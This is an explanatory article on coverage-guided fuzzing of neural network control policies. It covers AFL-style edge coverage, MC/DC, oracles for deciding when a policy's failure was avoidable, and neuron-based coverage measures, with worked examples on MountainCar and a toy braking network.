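# Coverage-guided fuzzing of neural network policies

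## What it means to fuzz a neural network policy

Coverage-guided fuzzing tests software with automatically generated inputs. The testing program, called a fuzzer, makes small random changes to inputs it already has, runs the software on each changed input, and keeps the ones that cause behaviour it has not yet recorded. Security testers use it on ordinary programs such as file parsers and image libraries. From 2018 researchers applied it to neural networks, and a few years later to neural network policies, which are networks that control something step by step, such as a simulated car, a walking robot, or an aircraft that has to avoid another aircraft. The purpose is to find, before anyone depends on the policy, situations in which it fails.

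Coverage-guided fuzzing needs a way to tell when an input has produced new behaviour. With an ordinary program, testers can check which code ran. A neural network runs nearly the same code every time, so testers have had to measure either something inside the network or the situations the policy gets into.

### Policies, episodes and the MountainCar task

A policy is a function that takes the current state, or an observation of it, and returns an action. The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which has four parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the next state (or the probability of each possible next state) once the policy has acted, and a reward function R that attaches a number to each step. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, list the policy itself as a fifth part, and other authors add a discount factor that weighs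 later rewards against immediate ones. These are differences of bookkeeping. What makes the process a Markov one is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before:

Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, …, s₀) = Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The MountainCar task is small enough to show all of this. A car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill, with an engine too weak to drive straight up. In Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, one of the environments in a standard software library for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the state is a pair of numbers: the position x, between −1.2 and 0.6, and the velocity v, between −0.07 and 0.07. Position alone would not do, because a car at −0.5 may be rolling either way. There are three actions: a = 0 pushes left, a = 1 leaves the engine off and a = 2 pushes right. Each step then follows two equations:

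vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + 0.001 (aₜ − 1) − 0.0025 cos(3xₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + vₜ₊₁

The cosine term represents gravity on a wavy slope. It is zero at the valley floor, near x = −0.52, and between about −0.39 and 0.39 it is stronger than the engine. One push to the right from rest at x = −0.5 gives the car a velocity of 0.00082 and moves it to −0.4992. If a policy only pushes right, the car will stall partway up and roll back, so it has to swing left first to gather speed.

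An episode is one run of the policy from a start state to an end condition. Here, Gymnasium starts the car at rest at a random position between −0.6 and −0.4. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends when the car reaches x = 0.5 or after 200 steps.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) used this task as the simplest of its three targets. The policy was a Deep Q-Network with 134,000 trainable weights. It estimated the future reward of each action, and the car took the action with the highest estimate. From random starts, the car failed to get past position 0.5 within 200 steps in 1.1% of episodes. Random testing would therefore need about ninety episodes to find each failure, which is tolerable for a toy task but slow in a driving simulator.

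The test input is whatever the tester sets before an episode. Kang and colleagues mutated the starting position and held the starting velocity fixed, so their input was a single number. The transitions are deterministic, and so is a policy that always takes its best-scoring action, so that number determines the whole episode. From the starting state, the policy's actions produce up to 200 more states.

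### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing of ordinary software goes round the following steps until the time runs out.

1. The tester supplies a few valid inputs, the seeds. They form the first pool (software testers also call it a corpus or a queue).
2. The fuzzer picks an input from the pool and mutates it, for instance by flipping bits, adding a small integer, deleting some bytes or splicing two inputs together.
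3. The program runs on the mutated input.
4. Instrumentation, which is extra code that the compiler inserts into the program, records which parts of it ran.
5. If the program crashed, the fuzzer saves the input as a failure. If the record shows something new, the input joins the pool. Otherwise the fuzzer discards it and goes back to step 2.

The mutations are unguided, so only step 5 directs the search. How well the loop works therefore depends on what counts as "something new". The most influential definition comes from American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a fuzzer by Zalewski. *AFL++* (Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues, 2020), the paper on AFL's community-maintained successor, describes AFL as the baseline for a wide range of fuzzing research.

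A compiled program consists of basic blocks, stretches of instructions that run from top to bottom without a jump, and an edge is a passage from one block to another. AFL gives each block a random number at compile time and adds a few instructions at every branch point. In outline they do this:

    index = current XOR previous
    count[index] = count[index] + 1
    previous = current, shifted right by one bit

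XOR compares two binary numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. The counts are stored in a 64 kB array, AFL's bitmap, with one byte for each edge. Suppose block A has the number 1100 and block B the number 1010. With the previous block's number shifted right by one bit, going from A to B gives 1010 XOR 0110 = 1100, and going from B to A gives 1100 XOR 0101 = 1001, so the two directions have separate entries. Without the shift, both would give 0110, and every block that jumps back to itself would give zero. Two unrelated edges can still share an entry by chance. *Technical Details*, AFL's original design notes, puts the collision rate at about 7% for a program with 10,000 branch points and 30% for one with 50,000. AFL's successor, AFL++, hosts these notes with a warning that they are rather outdated.

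After each run, the fuzzer compares the array with its record of all earlier runs. If the first run goes A→B→C→D→E and the second goes A→B→C→A→E, the second has two new edges, C→A and A→E, so AFL keeps its input. A third run that goes through A→B→C three times before continuing to D and E takes a new path but has no new edges, so AFL would discard its input if it judged by edges alone. This is deliberate, because a program with loops has practically endless distinct paths, and keeping an input for each would fill the pool.

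AFL relaxes the rule by using hit counts. It sorts the number of times each edge ran into ranges (1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, 128 or more). According to Fioraldi and colleagues, it keeps an input that brings any edge into a range that is new for that edge. AFL would therefore keep the third run, because A→B ran three times instead of once. A loop that runs 48 times instead of 47 stays in the same range, so that difference alone wouldn't make AFL keep the input.

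An input that reaches a new edge is worth keeping because it is a better starting point for later inputs. For example, a parser might check one header byte and then, in a separate branch, a second one. Random values for the two bytes pass both checks about once in 65,000 tries, but they pass the first check about once in 256. After the fuzzer stores an input that passes the first check, it can vary the second byte and pass the second check about once in 256 tries, so it does not have to guess both bytes at once.

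A small experiment in the design notes shows the effect. The target was GNU patch, a program that applies lists of changes ("diffs") to text files, and the only seed was a dummy text file that reached 163 edges.

| What the fuzzer kept | Edges reached | Test file with the highest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (blind, long run) | 265 | First four bytes of a diff |
| Inputs that reached a new block | 1,130 | Almost valid diff |
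| Inputs that reached a new edge | 2,070 | Diff with one chunk |
| Inputs with a new edge or a new hit-count range | 2,597 | Diff with four chunks |

This result comes from the developer's own test of one program, and it measures only how much code was reached. In a companion run on the same program, AFL's full rule found one crash and the other strategies found none. The broader evidence is stronger, and Wienczkowski (2026), in *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*, a survey of 55 studies, credits the fuzzing field with showing that feedback-guided generation of inputs substantially outperforms random exploration at finding vulnerabilities. That record made the loop attractive to people with neural networks to test.

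### Measures of code coverage

AFL uses edges to steer a search. Testers also use coverage to judge whether a finished set of tests is thorough enough, and for that purpose they have several criteria of differing strictness. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a NASA guide to the testing of aviation software, explain most of these:

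- Statement coverage: every executable statement runs at least once.
- Branch coverage, or decision coverage: every decision, such as the test in an if-statement, comes out true at least once and false at least once.
- Edge coverage: every possible passage from one basic block to another occurs at least once.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC): every decision takes both outcomes, every condition inside it takes both values, and the tests show that each condition can change the outcome independently.

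Suppose a controller brakes if A (there is an obstacle) or B (the light is red). Three tests are enough for MC/DC: "obstacle only", "red light only" and "neither". Only A differs between "obstacle only" and "neither", and the outcome changes, which shows that A affects the decision. Comparing "red light only" with "neither" shows the same for B. Testing only "both" and "neither" would give every condition both values and the decision both outcomes, but a program that mistakenly used "and" instead of "or" would pass.

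MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report decisions with 36 conditions in real avionics code. MC/DC needs at least 37 tests for a decision of that length, while testing every combination would take some 69 billion, or about 22 years at a hundred tests a second. This difference explains why MC/DC became the demanding but workable standard for code that lives depend on. *SWE-219*, a rule in NASA's software engineering handbook, requires 100% MC/DC for every software component identified as safety-critical, with a formal waiver for any shortfall.

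### Why code coverage is nearly silent on networks

The score on any of these measures reaches its maximum almost at once for a neural network. A typical MountainCar policy multiplies the two state numbers by a matrix of weights, sets the negative results to zero, multiplies by the next matrix, and continues until it produces three scores, one for each action. It performs the same operations, just on different numbers, whether the car is standing at the bottom of the valley or racing up the left slope.

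*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018), which brought coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks, started from the observation that the path through a network's code is mostly independent of the input values. The code may contain many branches, but many of them depend on the size of the matrices, which the architecture fixes. A fuzzer such as AFL would find new edges in the first few inputs and then discard nearly all the rest, including inputs on which the network behaves quite differently.

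*DeepXplore* (2017) measured both line coverage and neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates. Ten randomly picked inputs reached 100% line coverage on every network in the comparison, but at most about 33% neuron coverage, and no more than 3.9% on the driving networks. The contrast is a little less informative than it seems, because the lines were Python, which in such programs mostly calls compiled libraries. Full line coverage was therefore close to guaranteed. Odena and Goodfellow's argument about matrix sizes, unlike this measurement, also applies to the compiled code.

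MC/DC is no more useful, because it applies to decisions that a programmer wrote, and a network has hardly any whose conditions a tester could vary. In *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) describe the logic of such a program as learned rather than coded. The MountainCar policy's logic is in its 134,000 weights, which take part in the same multiplications every time the policy runs.

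Code coverage is still somewhat useful for the software around the policy. The MountainCar simulator has code that stops the car when it hits the left wall, and a fuzzer that tracks the simulator's control-flow edges would detect the first episode in which that code runs. After that, code coverage would provide little to guide the search.

### Two substitutes, and what is different about a policy

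Testers have replaced code coverage with two kinds of measure. Activation coverage measures how much of a chosen set of neuron values or activation patterns (which neurons are on and which are off) the tests have reached. TensorFuzz uses a version that counts an input as new when its activations are far enough from their nearest stored neighbour. State diversity is measured outside the network, by how much the states or sequences of states in the tests differ from one another.

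Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 papers in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* and found measures of coverage for a model's internal states, inputs and outputs. Using coverage to generate tests assumes that tests which exercise more of a model's behaviour are more likely to uncover errors. For neural networks, this is a hypothesis that needs checking, because an active neuron has no specified purpose, unlike a line of code.

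Mazouni and colleagues observe that much of the work on checking networks concerns single calls, such as classifying one image. The tester can give an image classifier any picture, and one call is a complete test. A single call to a policy is only part of a test, because each action changes the state, which becomes the next input, until the episode ends. A MountainCar policy usually fails because a series of badly timed pushes leaves the car without enough speed, and rarely because of one bad push.

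The policy's actions also determine which states can occur. A tester could feed the network x = 0.4, v = −0.07 and might well activate neurons that no other test had reached. But a car in that state would have been past the flag two steps earlier, where the episode would already have ended, so no episode that starts in the valley can contain it. Such inputs can raise coverage without testing a situation the policy could encounter. Similarly, Pang and colleagues point out that in driving, changing one frame in the middle of a run breaks its continuity with the frames around it, and an error found that way may not correspond to anything on a road. They therefore mutate only the initial state and let the policy generate the rest.

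With that restriction the fuzzing loop carries over almost part for part.

| Part of the loop | Ordinary program | MountainCar policy |
|---|---|---|
| Test input | A file | A starting position |
| One execution | One run of the program | One episode of up to 200 steps |
| Failure | A crash | No arrival at the flag in time |
| Reason to keep an input | New edge or hit-count range | New activation pattern, or unfamiliar states |

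When an initial state leads to a failure, Pang and colleagues' fuzzer saves it in a separate set. It returns other initial states to the pool if the policy earned less reward than it did from the parent input, or if the sequence of states was unlike earlier ones. They compare this "freshness" to code coverage in software fuzzing, and consider neuron coverage unsuitable for the purpose. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, also guide testing by the novelty of the states that an episode passes through. Both groups also have a practical reason to track states, since a tester who buys a driving policy from a supplier can usually watch where the car goes but cannot read the network's activations.

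The two kinds of measure are related. In a policy without memory, the current state determines every activation, so a new activation pattern always requires a new state. But different states can produce the same pattern. For example, a car at −0.50 and a car at −0.49 may well activate exactly the same neurons. State diversity can therefore distinguish episodes that activation patterns do not, though some of the differences it detects will not affect what the policy does.

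## Choosing the test inputs and deciding what counts as a failure

Activation coverage and state diversity both describe what happened in an episode, but neither shows whether the policy did its job. That takes an oracle, the procedure that decides whether an episode shows a failure. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it in two steps:

O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π))

Here x is the test input, and exec runs the policy π from x and returns the resulting sequence of states. TC, the testing criterion, returns 1 if that sequence counts as a failure and 0 otherwise. The tester has to choose both x and TC. If x is impossible or TC is crude, the fuzzer will report failures that no policy could have avoided.

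### What a tester can vary

The simplest thing to vary is the initial state, such as the starting position in MountainCar. Kang and colleagues' other two targets have much larger inputs. BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot on rough ground, takes 15 numbers, some of which describe the terrain, and the fuzzer may change all of them. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, takes 66 numbers, which set the route, the weather, the state of the tested car and the positions of the other vehicles. The fuzzer may change 63 of these. In simulators of this size, the fuzzer can treat the initial state and the environment's configuration as one input, as long as the simulator accepts the numbers before the episode starts.

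Many simulators also make random choices during an episode, so the same starting state may lead to a pass once and a failure the next time. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* therefore defines each test input as a state paired with a key that fixes all the randomness in the simulator. Because the policy also always takes its most likely action, the episode is exactly repeatable. This only works if the tester can set the simulator's random seed.

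A random walk can provide a starting point for a test in the middle of a task. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) starts from a stored state or a fresh initial one, applies a random number of actions, and uses the resulting state as the start of a new test. Its walks have at most 3 steps in Highway, a two-lane driving game in which random driving soon ends in a crash, and at most 25 in LunarLander, where the policy has to land a spacecraft. The simulator must be able to draw a random initial state, take one step, set the random seed, and set the state. Setting the state is the most demanding, since the simulator has to restore every variable that affects what happens next. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) limits its walks to five actions and skips any action that provably makes the task unsolvable. That requires a planning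 model, a formal description of what each action needs and changes. Both methods can also bias the walks, for example towards states where the policy does badly.

A random walk ends in a state that the environment can produce, but the policy may never reach that state by itself. How much a failure from such a state matters depends on how people will use the policy. For a driving policy, it matters a great deal if a human driver may hand over control halfway through a manoeuvre, and less if the policy always drives from the start.

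If the tester cannot set the simulator's state directly, they can replay a list of actions from the beginning and then let the policy take over. Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues did this with the video game Super Mario Bros. in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A depth-first search tried actions until it found a sequence that completed the level, backing up whenever Mario died. The researchers used the places where it backed up to find what they call boundary states, where Mario can still survive but one wrong action may make his death unavoidable. Each test replayed the successful sequence up to a boundary state and then gave the policy control for 40 steps. The policy failed the test if Mario died within those steps. In the simplest set of tests, the policy with the largest choice of actions failed about 38% of the time, and one that could only run and jump to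 the right failed 10% of the time.

This method needs only the ability to play the game and see how it ends, not access to the exact state. If the game is random, the search has to repeat an action log(1 − c)/log(1 − p) times to see an outcome of probability p at least once with confidence c, which is 22 times for p = 0.1 and c = 90%. Replaying a list of actions can also end the game before the test begins, and Tappler and colleagues treat a test as invalid if this happens consistently.

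### Inputs that could never occur

Pang and colleagues do not change states in mid-episode, because doing so breaks the continuity with earlier steps. Suppose a driving simulator advances a tenth of a second at a time, and the tester moves a pedestrian five metres between two steps. The pedestrian then appears to move at 50 metres a second, which will mislead any policy that estimates speed from successive frames.

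Splicing recorded episodes carries a similar risk. STARLA (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2022) uses a genetic algorithm to evolve new episodes from stored data, which avoids many runs of the policy. But as *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, the policy might have acted differently at some step, so the tester has to validate the faulty episodes against it.

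Initial states can be impossible too. Pang and colleagues keep their mutations within the legitimate state space and require each mutated initial state to be realistic and solvable. Limits on each variable don't rule out every impossible state, because two cars can each be in a permitted position and still overlap. According to Kang and colleagues, a configuration's feasibility in CARLA depends on so many implicit constraints that checking each one is impractical.

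Excluding inputs by hand also has risks. Kang and colleagues fixed the starting velocity in MountainCar to avoid invalid inputs. They give a start at rest on the valley floor as an example of an invalid input, but this is doubtful, because Gymnasium's random starts include it and a good policy can escape from there by swinging the car back and forth.

### Crashes, time-outs and low rewards

The weakest oracle checks only how the episode ended. In MountainCar, a failure is reaching the 200-step time-out. Kang and colleagues record a crash in BipedalWalker if the robot falls within 300 steps, and in CARLA if the car collides or does not reach its destination within 200 steps. This kind of check takes almost no computation and rarely misses the event it is meant to detect, but it does not show whether the policy could have done better.

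Other testers set a threshold for the total reward. AgentFuzz, a fuzzer that Kang and colleagues describe but do not test, labels an episode as failed if its reward is below a preset value. This catches poor behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. In MountainCar, where each step subtracts one point, with a threshold of −150 any episode longer than 150 steps would count as a failure, even if the car reached the flag. But a fixed threshold ignores how hard the start was, and the best possible policy might need 160 steps from some starts. A reward below the threshold is therefore no better evidence than a crash that the policy caused the failure.

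### Succeeding on the harder task and failing on the easier one

Metamorphic testing is a technique from ordinary software testing for cases where nobody knows the correct output. The tester runs the program on two related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. Eniser and colleagues apply this to policies by comparing how a policy performs in a state and in an easier version of it, called a relaxation. In Highway they remove a car ahead of the tested car, in LunarLander they lower the ground, and in BipedalWalker they smooth the terrain. If the policy succeeds in the harder state but fails in the easier one, the failure was avoidable.

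The argument takes one line. Let P(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails from state s, and P*(s) the lowest probability that any policy can achieve there. If t is easier than s, and the policy fails more often on t, then

P(π, t) > P(π, s) ≥ P*(s) ≥ P*(t)

The tester observes the first inequality. The second holds because no policy can beat the best one, and the third holds because t is easier. So the policy fails from t more often than it needs to. In Highway, for example, the policy could have driven as if the missing car were still there.

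The oracle takes a state from which the policy fails and creates up to 500 harder versions by adding a car at a safe distance. It runs the policy on each version with the same random seed. If the policy succeeds on any of them, the original failure counts as avoidable. The changes have to be small, because a policy that fails on an easy road will seldom succeed on a much harder one.

Highway is simple enough that the avoidable failures can be computed exactly. With one fixed seed for each test, an average of 79.8 failures per run were avoidable, and the metamorphic oracle found 71.2 of them. A simpler rule, that the policy should not change its action when the road gets easier, found only 40.3. Fixing the seed makes these verdicts slightly less certain, because a decision that ends badly under one set of random events may still be the best one on average. In LunarLander, however, 98% of the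 failures that the oracle flagged with a fixed seed were confirmed over 50 runs with different random events.

The oracle depends on the state it treats as easier actually being easier. This is a safe assumption in Highway, where other cars keep a constant speed and never change lanes. In a simulator with reactive traffic, removing one car might let another speed up and close the gap, so the third inequality might not hold.

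### A second policy

A tester who has another policy for the same task can run both from the same starting point. Kang and colleagues use this as their validity check. For each task, their validation policy is the one with the lowest failure rate in random testing.

| Task | Validation policy | Its failure rate in random testing |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | PPO | 0% |
| BipedalWalker | SAC | 0% |
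| CARLA | CaRL | 2.5% |

A failure of the tested policy counts only if the validation policy completes the task from the same input. In a deterministic task like MountainCar, the validation policy's success effectively proves that the task could be completed from that start. Where traffic behaves randomly, both policies must also face the same random events, since otherwise one may succeed only because it faced easier events.

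The check is conservative and discards real failures when a solution exists but the validation policy also fails to find it. For example, if cyclists coming out from behind parked vans were rare in both driving policies' training, both might brake too late, and the check would treat the input as invalid. A tester may be particularly interested in such a failure because it suggests a weakness that other policies trained in the same way will share.

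In CARLA, the tested policy failed in 7.2% of random configurations and the validation policy in 2.5%. If the tested policy failed everywhere the validation policy did, the check would discard about a third of its failures, though some of those configurations may have been impossible. The rates of 0% may also understate the problem, because they come from random inputs. A fuzzer searches for difficult inputs, on which a validation policy may fail much more often.

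### Proof that a better course existed

Steinmetz and colleagues define a bug without reference to crashes or thresholds. Let Vπ(s) be the cost of following policy π from state s, which is infinite if the policy never reaches the goal, and let V*(s) be the lowest cost that any policy can achieve from s. The state s is a bug in π if

|Vπ(s) − V*(s)| > 0

which, for costs, means that Vπ(s) is greater than V*(s). If a MountainCar policy took 140 steps from a start where 110 were enough, that start would be a bug with a gap of 30, even though the car reached the flag. The tester can also choose a narrower objective. If the only thing that matters is avoiding a crash, the cost can be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise.

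Finding V*(s) means solving the task optimally, and people usually train a policy because they can't do that. But the tester does not need the exact value. Any alternative with a cost H below Vπ(s) is enough to show that the policy is suboptimal, because V*(s) is at most H. Planning research offers many optimistic estimates of the best cost, but these can't confirm a bug, because the policy may still be optimal even if the estimate is far below its cost. Steinmetz and colleagues prove that a tester with only upper and lower estimates can confirm a bug only by finding a better solution. Such a solution can come from a second policy or from search.

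They tested several kinds of search on neural policies for standard planning puzzles. Their Lookahead oracle tries sequences of up to two other actions and then returns control to the policy. Of the states from which the policy had failed to reach the goal, Lookahead confirmed 98% as bugs in Transport (a delivery task), 65% in Blocksworld (stacking blocks) and 20% in VisitAll. An even simpler oracle confirmed all of them, because every action in these three puzzles can be undone, so a solution always exists and any failure is avoidable. It is harder to detect solutions that reach the goal wastefully. In Blocksworld, Lookahead confirmed that a better solution existed for 49% of the states that the policy had solved, and Aras, a separate program that improves existing plans, did so for 20%. In Transport, Aras confirmed 49% and Lookahead 37%. Nobody knows how many wasteful solutions both oracles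 missed, because optimal planning was infeasible for most of the puzzles.

Under this definition, a bug is a state, and the policy's action in that state may be good. Steinmetz and colleagues illustrate this with two states, each with one action that leads to the goal and one that leads to the other state. If reaching the goal is all that counts, moving to the other state is harmless, because the goal can still be reached from there. But a policy that makes this move in both states goes back and forth forever, and checking each action separately would not reveal the error.

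### An unsafe run, a bug and a fault

Even after a tester identifies a state as a bug, the decision that caused the harm may be many steps away. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a state as safe if some policy can guarantee avoiding danger from there.

- An unsafe run is a run of the policy that reaches a dangerous state.
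- A bug is a safe state from which the policy can nevertheless reach danger.
- A fault is a single decision, a state together with the policy's action there, that can take the system from a safe state to one that is no longer safe.

Suppose a car drives along a row of cells towards a wall. At each step the policy raises the speed by one, lowers it by one or leaves it unchanged, and the car then moves that many cells. Braking from speed v takes the car another (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 cells, so it can stop in time if at least that many cells are free. The policy accelerates while more than three cells are free and otherwise brakes.

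| Free cells | Speed | Cells needed to stop | Policy's action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | Accelerate | Bug |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | Accelerate | Bug, and this decision is the fault |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | Brake | Crash no longer avoidable |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | Brake | Crash no longer avoidable |

The next move takes the car into the wall, so the whole sequence is an unsafe run. A crash oracle would report only that. The first two states are bugs, because a policy that braked in either one would have stopped in time. With a cost of 1 for a crash, Vπ is 1 and V* is 0 in both. In the last two states both values are 1, so there is no gap and no bug. The car could still stop after accelerating with ten free cells, but not after accelerating with seven. The last two actions before the crash were correct but came too late. In Jain and colleagues' own driving example, a policy accelerates towards a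 wall, and even the state in which the car turned a corner 27 steps earlier is a bug.

To avoid crashing, this car would have to depart from the policy twice in a row. If it braked only once, with seven cells free, it would have speed 2 and five free cells, and the policy would accelerate again and crash. Jain and colleagues call a state an r-bug if at most r departures are enough to avoid the failure, so this state is a 2-bug but not a 1-bug. They suggest that a bug with a small r may be easier to repair.

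Their testing pipeline follows the same three levels. First, a fuzzer runs the policy and, where the environment could respond in several ways, favours the responses that seem closest to danger. An oracle then searches for safe alternatives from the states on the unsafe run to identify which of those states are bugs. Finally, fault analysis works backwards from the end of the run, reusing earlier results, to find decisions that led from a safe state to an unsafe one. This last stage is the most demanding because it has to prove that no safe alternative remained after the decision. The main algorithm found at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, and nearly always exactly one. A run contains no fault if it had no safe alternative from the start.

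Most bug searches took a fraction of a second, but the tasks were puzzles and small control problems with a complete formal model. CARLA has no such model, so checking against a second policy is more realistic there. The guarantee in the definition of a safe state is also strict. If the brakes could fail at any step, no moving car with a wall ahead would be in a safe state, and the fault would be the decision to set off. Eniser and colleagues' definition, which compares probabilities of failure, is more useful when some risk is unavoidable.

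### How a weak oracle inflates the count

The oracle classifies each episode as a pass or a failure after it has run, regardless of which coverage measure guided the fuzzer. If it counts every crash as a bug, it will include crashes that no policy could have avoided. Eniser and colleagues looked for ways to avoid the LunarLander failures in their test pool and found that at least half were unavoidable, so counting every crash would have given at least twice the real number of bugs.

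Counting unavoidable failures can also distort comparisons between fuzzers, because the proportion of such failures can differ from one fuzzer to another. Suppose one fuzzer reports 100 crashes, of which 20 were avoidable, and another reports 60, of which 40 were avoidable. The first fuzzer has the higher crash count, although the second found twice as many bugs. Better coverage does not correct this error and may make it worse. For example, a car that starts the episode a metre from a wall at full speed is likely to produce both unusual activations and unfamiliar states, so either measure of coverage could lead the fuzzer to keep such inputs and mutate them further.

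The number of failures also depends on what is counted. Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if either the initial state or the sequence of states differs, so two nearly identical starts can add two crashes to the total. Counting bugs can also exaggerate the number of faults, because every safe state on the way to a crash counts as a bug. The run towards the wall contains two bugs and one fault, and a longer approach could contain dozens of bugs but only one bad decision.

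## Measuring which activation patterns the tests have reached

After the oracle classifies an episode, the fuzzer still has to determine whether the policy did anything new in it. One way is to check which of the network's neurons were active. Researchers have developed dozens of measures from this idea, which differ mainly in how much they record. Some check only whether each neuron has ever been active, while others compare the exact output values of a whole layer.

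### Activation patterns and linear regions

A typical hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result z through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns max(0, z). The neuron is on if z is above 0 and off otherwise. The activation pattern for a state lists a 1 for each chosen neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off.

Consider a toy policy that operates a car's brake. Its inputs are the position p and the velocity v, both between −1 and 1, and it has one hidden layer of three neurons:

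h₁ = max(0, p + v)

h₂ = max(0, p − v)

h₃ = max(0, v − 0.5)

The action is a braking force, u = h₁ + h₂ + 6h₃. Each neuron that is on adds a linear expression to this sum and the others add nothing, so each pattern has its own linear formula for the braking force.

| Pattern (h₁, h₂, h₃) | Example state (p, v) | Braking force |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | (−0.5, 0) | 0 |
| 100 | (0, 0.3) | p + v |
| 010 | (0, −0.5) | p − v |
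| 110 | (0.6, 0) | 2p |
| 001 | (−0.9, 0.7) | 6v − 3 |
| 101 | (0, 0.7) | p + 7v − 3 |
| 111 | (0.9, 0.7) | 2p + 6v − 3 |
| 011 | None | None |

Three neurons could give eight patterns, but 011 cannot occur. It would require v above 0.5 and p above v, but then p + v would be above 1 and h₁ would also be on.

Geometrically, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of p and v, and the three lines p + v = 0, p − v = 0 and v = 0.5 cut the plane into seven regions. It is easy to count how many regions n lines can make. The k-th line crosses the earlier ones in at most k − 1 points, which divide it into at most k pieces. Each piece splits one region in two, so the line adds at most k regions. Starting from one region, n lines give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + n). With d inputs instead of two, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and the general bound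 is

number of patterns ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of n. For three neurons and two inputs this gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, so the toy policy reaches the maximum. For 64 neurons and two inputs it gives 1 + 64 + 2,016 = 2,081, whereas 2⁶⁴ is about 18 billion billion. With four inputs the limit rises to 679,121. Once there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the bound equals 2ⁿ and no longer rules anything out, which is the usual situation for a policy that takes camera images.

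The bound applies to a single layer. Within each region of the first layer, the second layer's inputs are linear in p and v, so a second layer with another 64 neurons can split that region into at most 2,081 parts. Two such layers can therefore produce at most 2,081 × 2,081 patterns, or about 4.3 million.

The network applies the same linear formula to every state in a region, much as a program runs the same instructions on every input that takes the same path. But one test does not fully check a region. Suppose the car treats any braking force u above 1 as emergency braking. The states (0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0) both have the pattern 110, but their braking forces are 0.8 and 1.2, so only the second triggers an emergency stop.

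### Measures that treat each neuron separately

The oldest measure of activation coverage is neuron coverage, from *DeepXplore*. For a set of tests T, a set of neurons N and a threshold t, it is

NCov(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

where out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x. (The paper's printed formula has "for all x", but its text makes clear that one input is enough.) Neuron coverage keeps one yes-or-no record for each neuron. With t = 0, the single state (0.9, 0.7) gives the toy policy 100%, because it turns on all three neurons at once.

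Some evidence suggests that active neurons reflect the kind of input a network receives. *DeepXplore* compared the neurons that different pictures activated in a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons. Each picture activated about 84. On average, two pictures of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons, while two pictures of different digits shared 45.9. Neuron coverage loses much of this information because it does not record which neurons were active together.

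The score also depends heavily on the threshold. The *DeepXplore* researchers used t = 0 in their main search for errors but t = 0.75 when they compared neuron coverage with code coverage. For networks whose layers had outputs in different ranges, they first rescaled the outputs of each layer:

scaled output = (output − lowest in layer) / (highest in layer − lowest in layer)

After this step the strongest neuron in a layer always has the value 1, so it counts as active even if its original output was tiny. A neuron can also go from active to inactive without any change in its own output, because another neuron in its layer became stronger.

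Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, replaced the single threshold with a range. For each neuron they take the lowest and highest output that it produced on the training data, and divide the interval between them into k equal sections. The k-multisection coverage is the share of these sections that the tests reach:

KMNCov(T, k) = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

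Suppose the toy policy's training covered the whole range of p and v. Then h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and h₃ lies between 0 and 0.5. With k = 4, the three neurons have twelve sections in total. The state (0.9, 0.7) gives the outputs 1.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which reach one section per neuron, or 25% of the total. Adding the state (0.6, 0) gives the outputs 0.6, 0.6 and 0, which reach three new sections and raise the score to 50%.

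Ma and colleagues call outputs beyond the training range corner cases, and neuron boundary coverage measures how many of these the tests reach:

NBCov(T) = (neurons pushed above their highest training value + neurons pushed below their lowest) / (2 × |N|)

Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the neurons that tests push above their training maximum, and divides by |N|. If the tester measures outputs after the ReLU, a neuron that was off at least once in training has a minimum of 0, and no test can go below that because a ReLU never returns a negative number. If every neuron was off at least once, boundary coverage cannot exceed 50%.

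For a policy, the tester must also decide which states count as training data. Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of examples because the policy collects its own states as it learns, and the early states come from a much less capable version of the policy. A tester who did not keep the training states can estimate the ranges from random episodes, but the estimated ranges will usually be narrower, so more outputs will count as corner cases.

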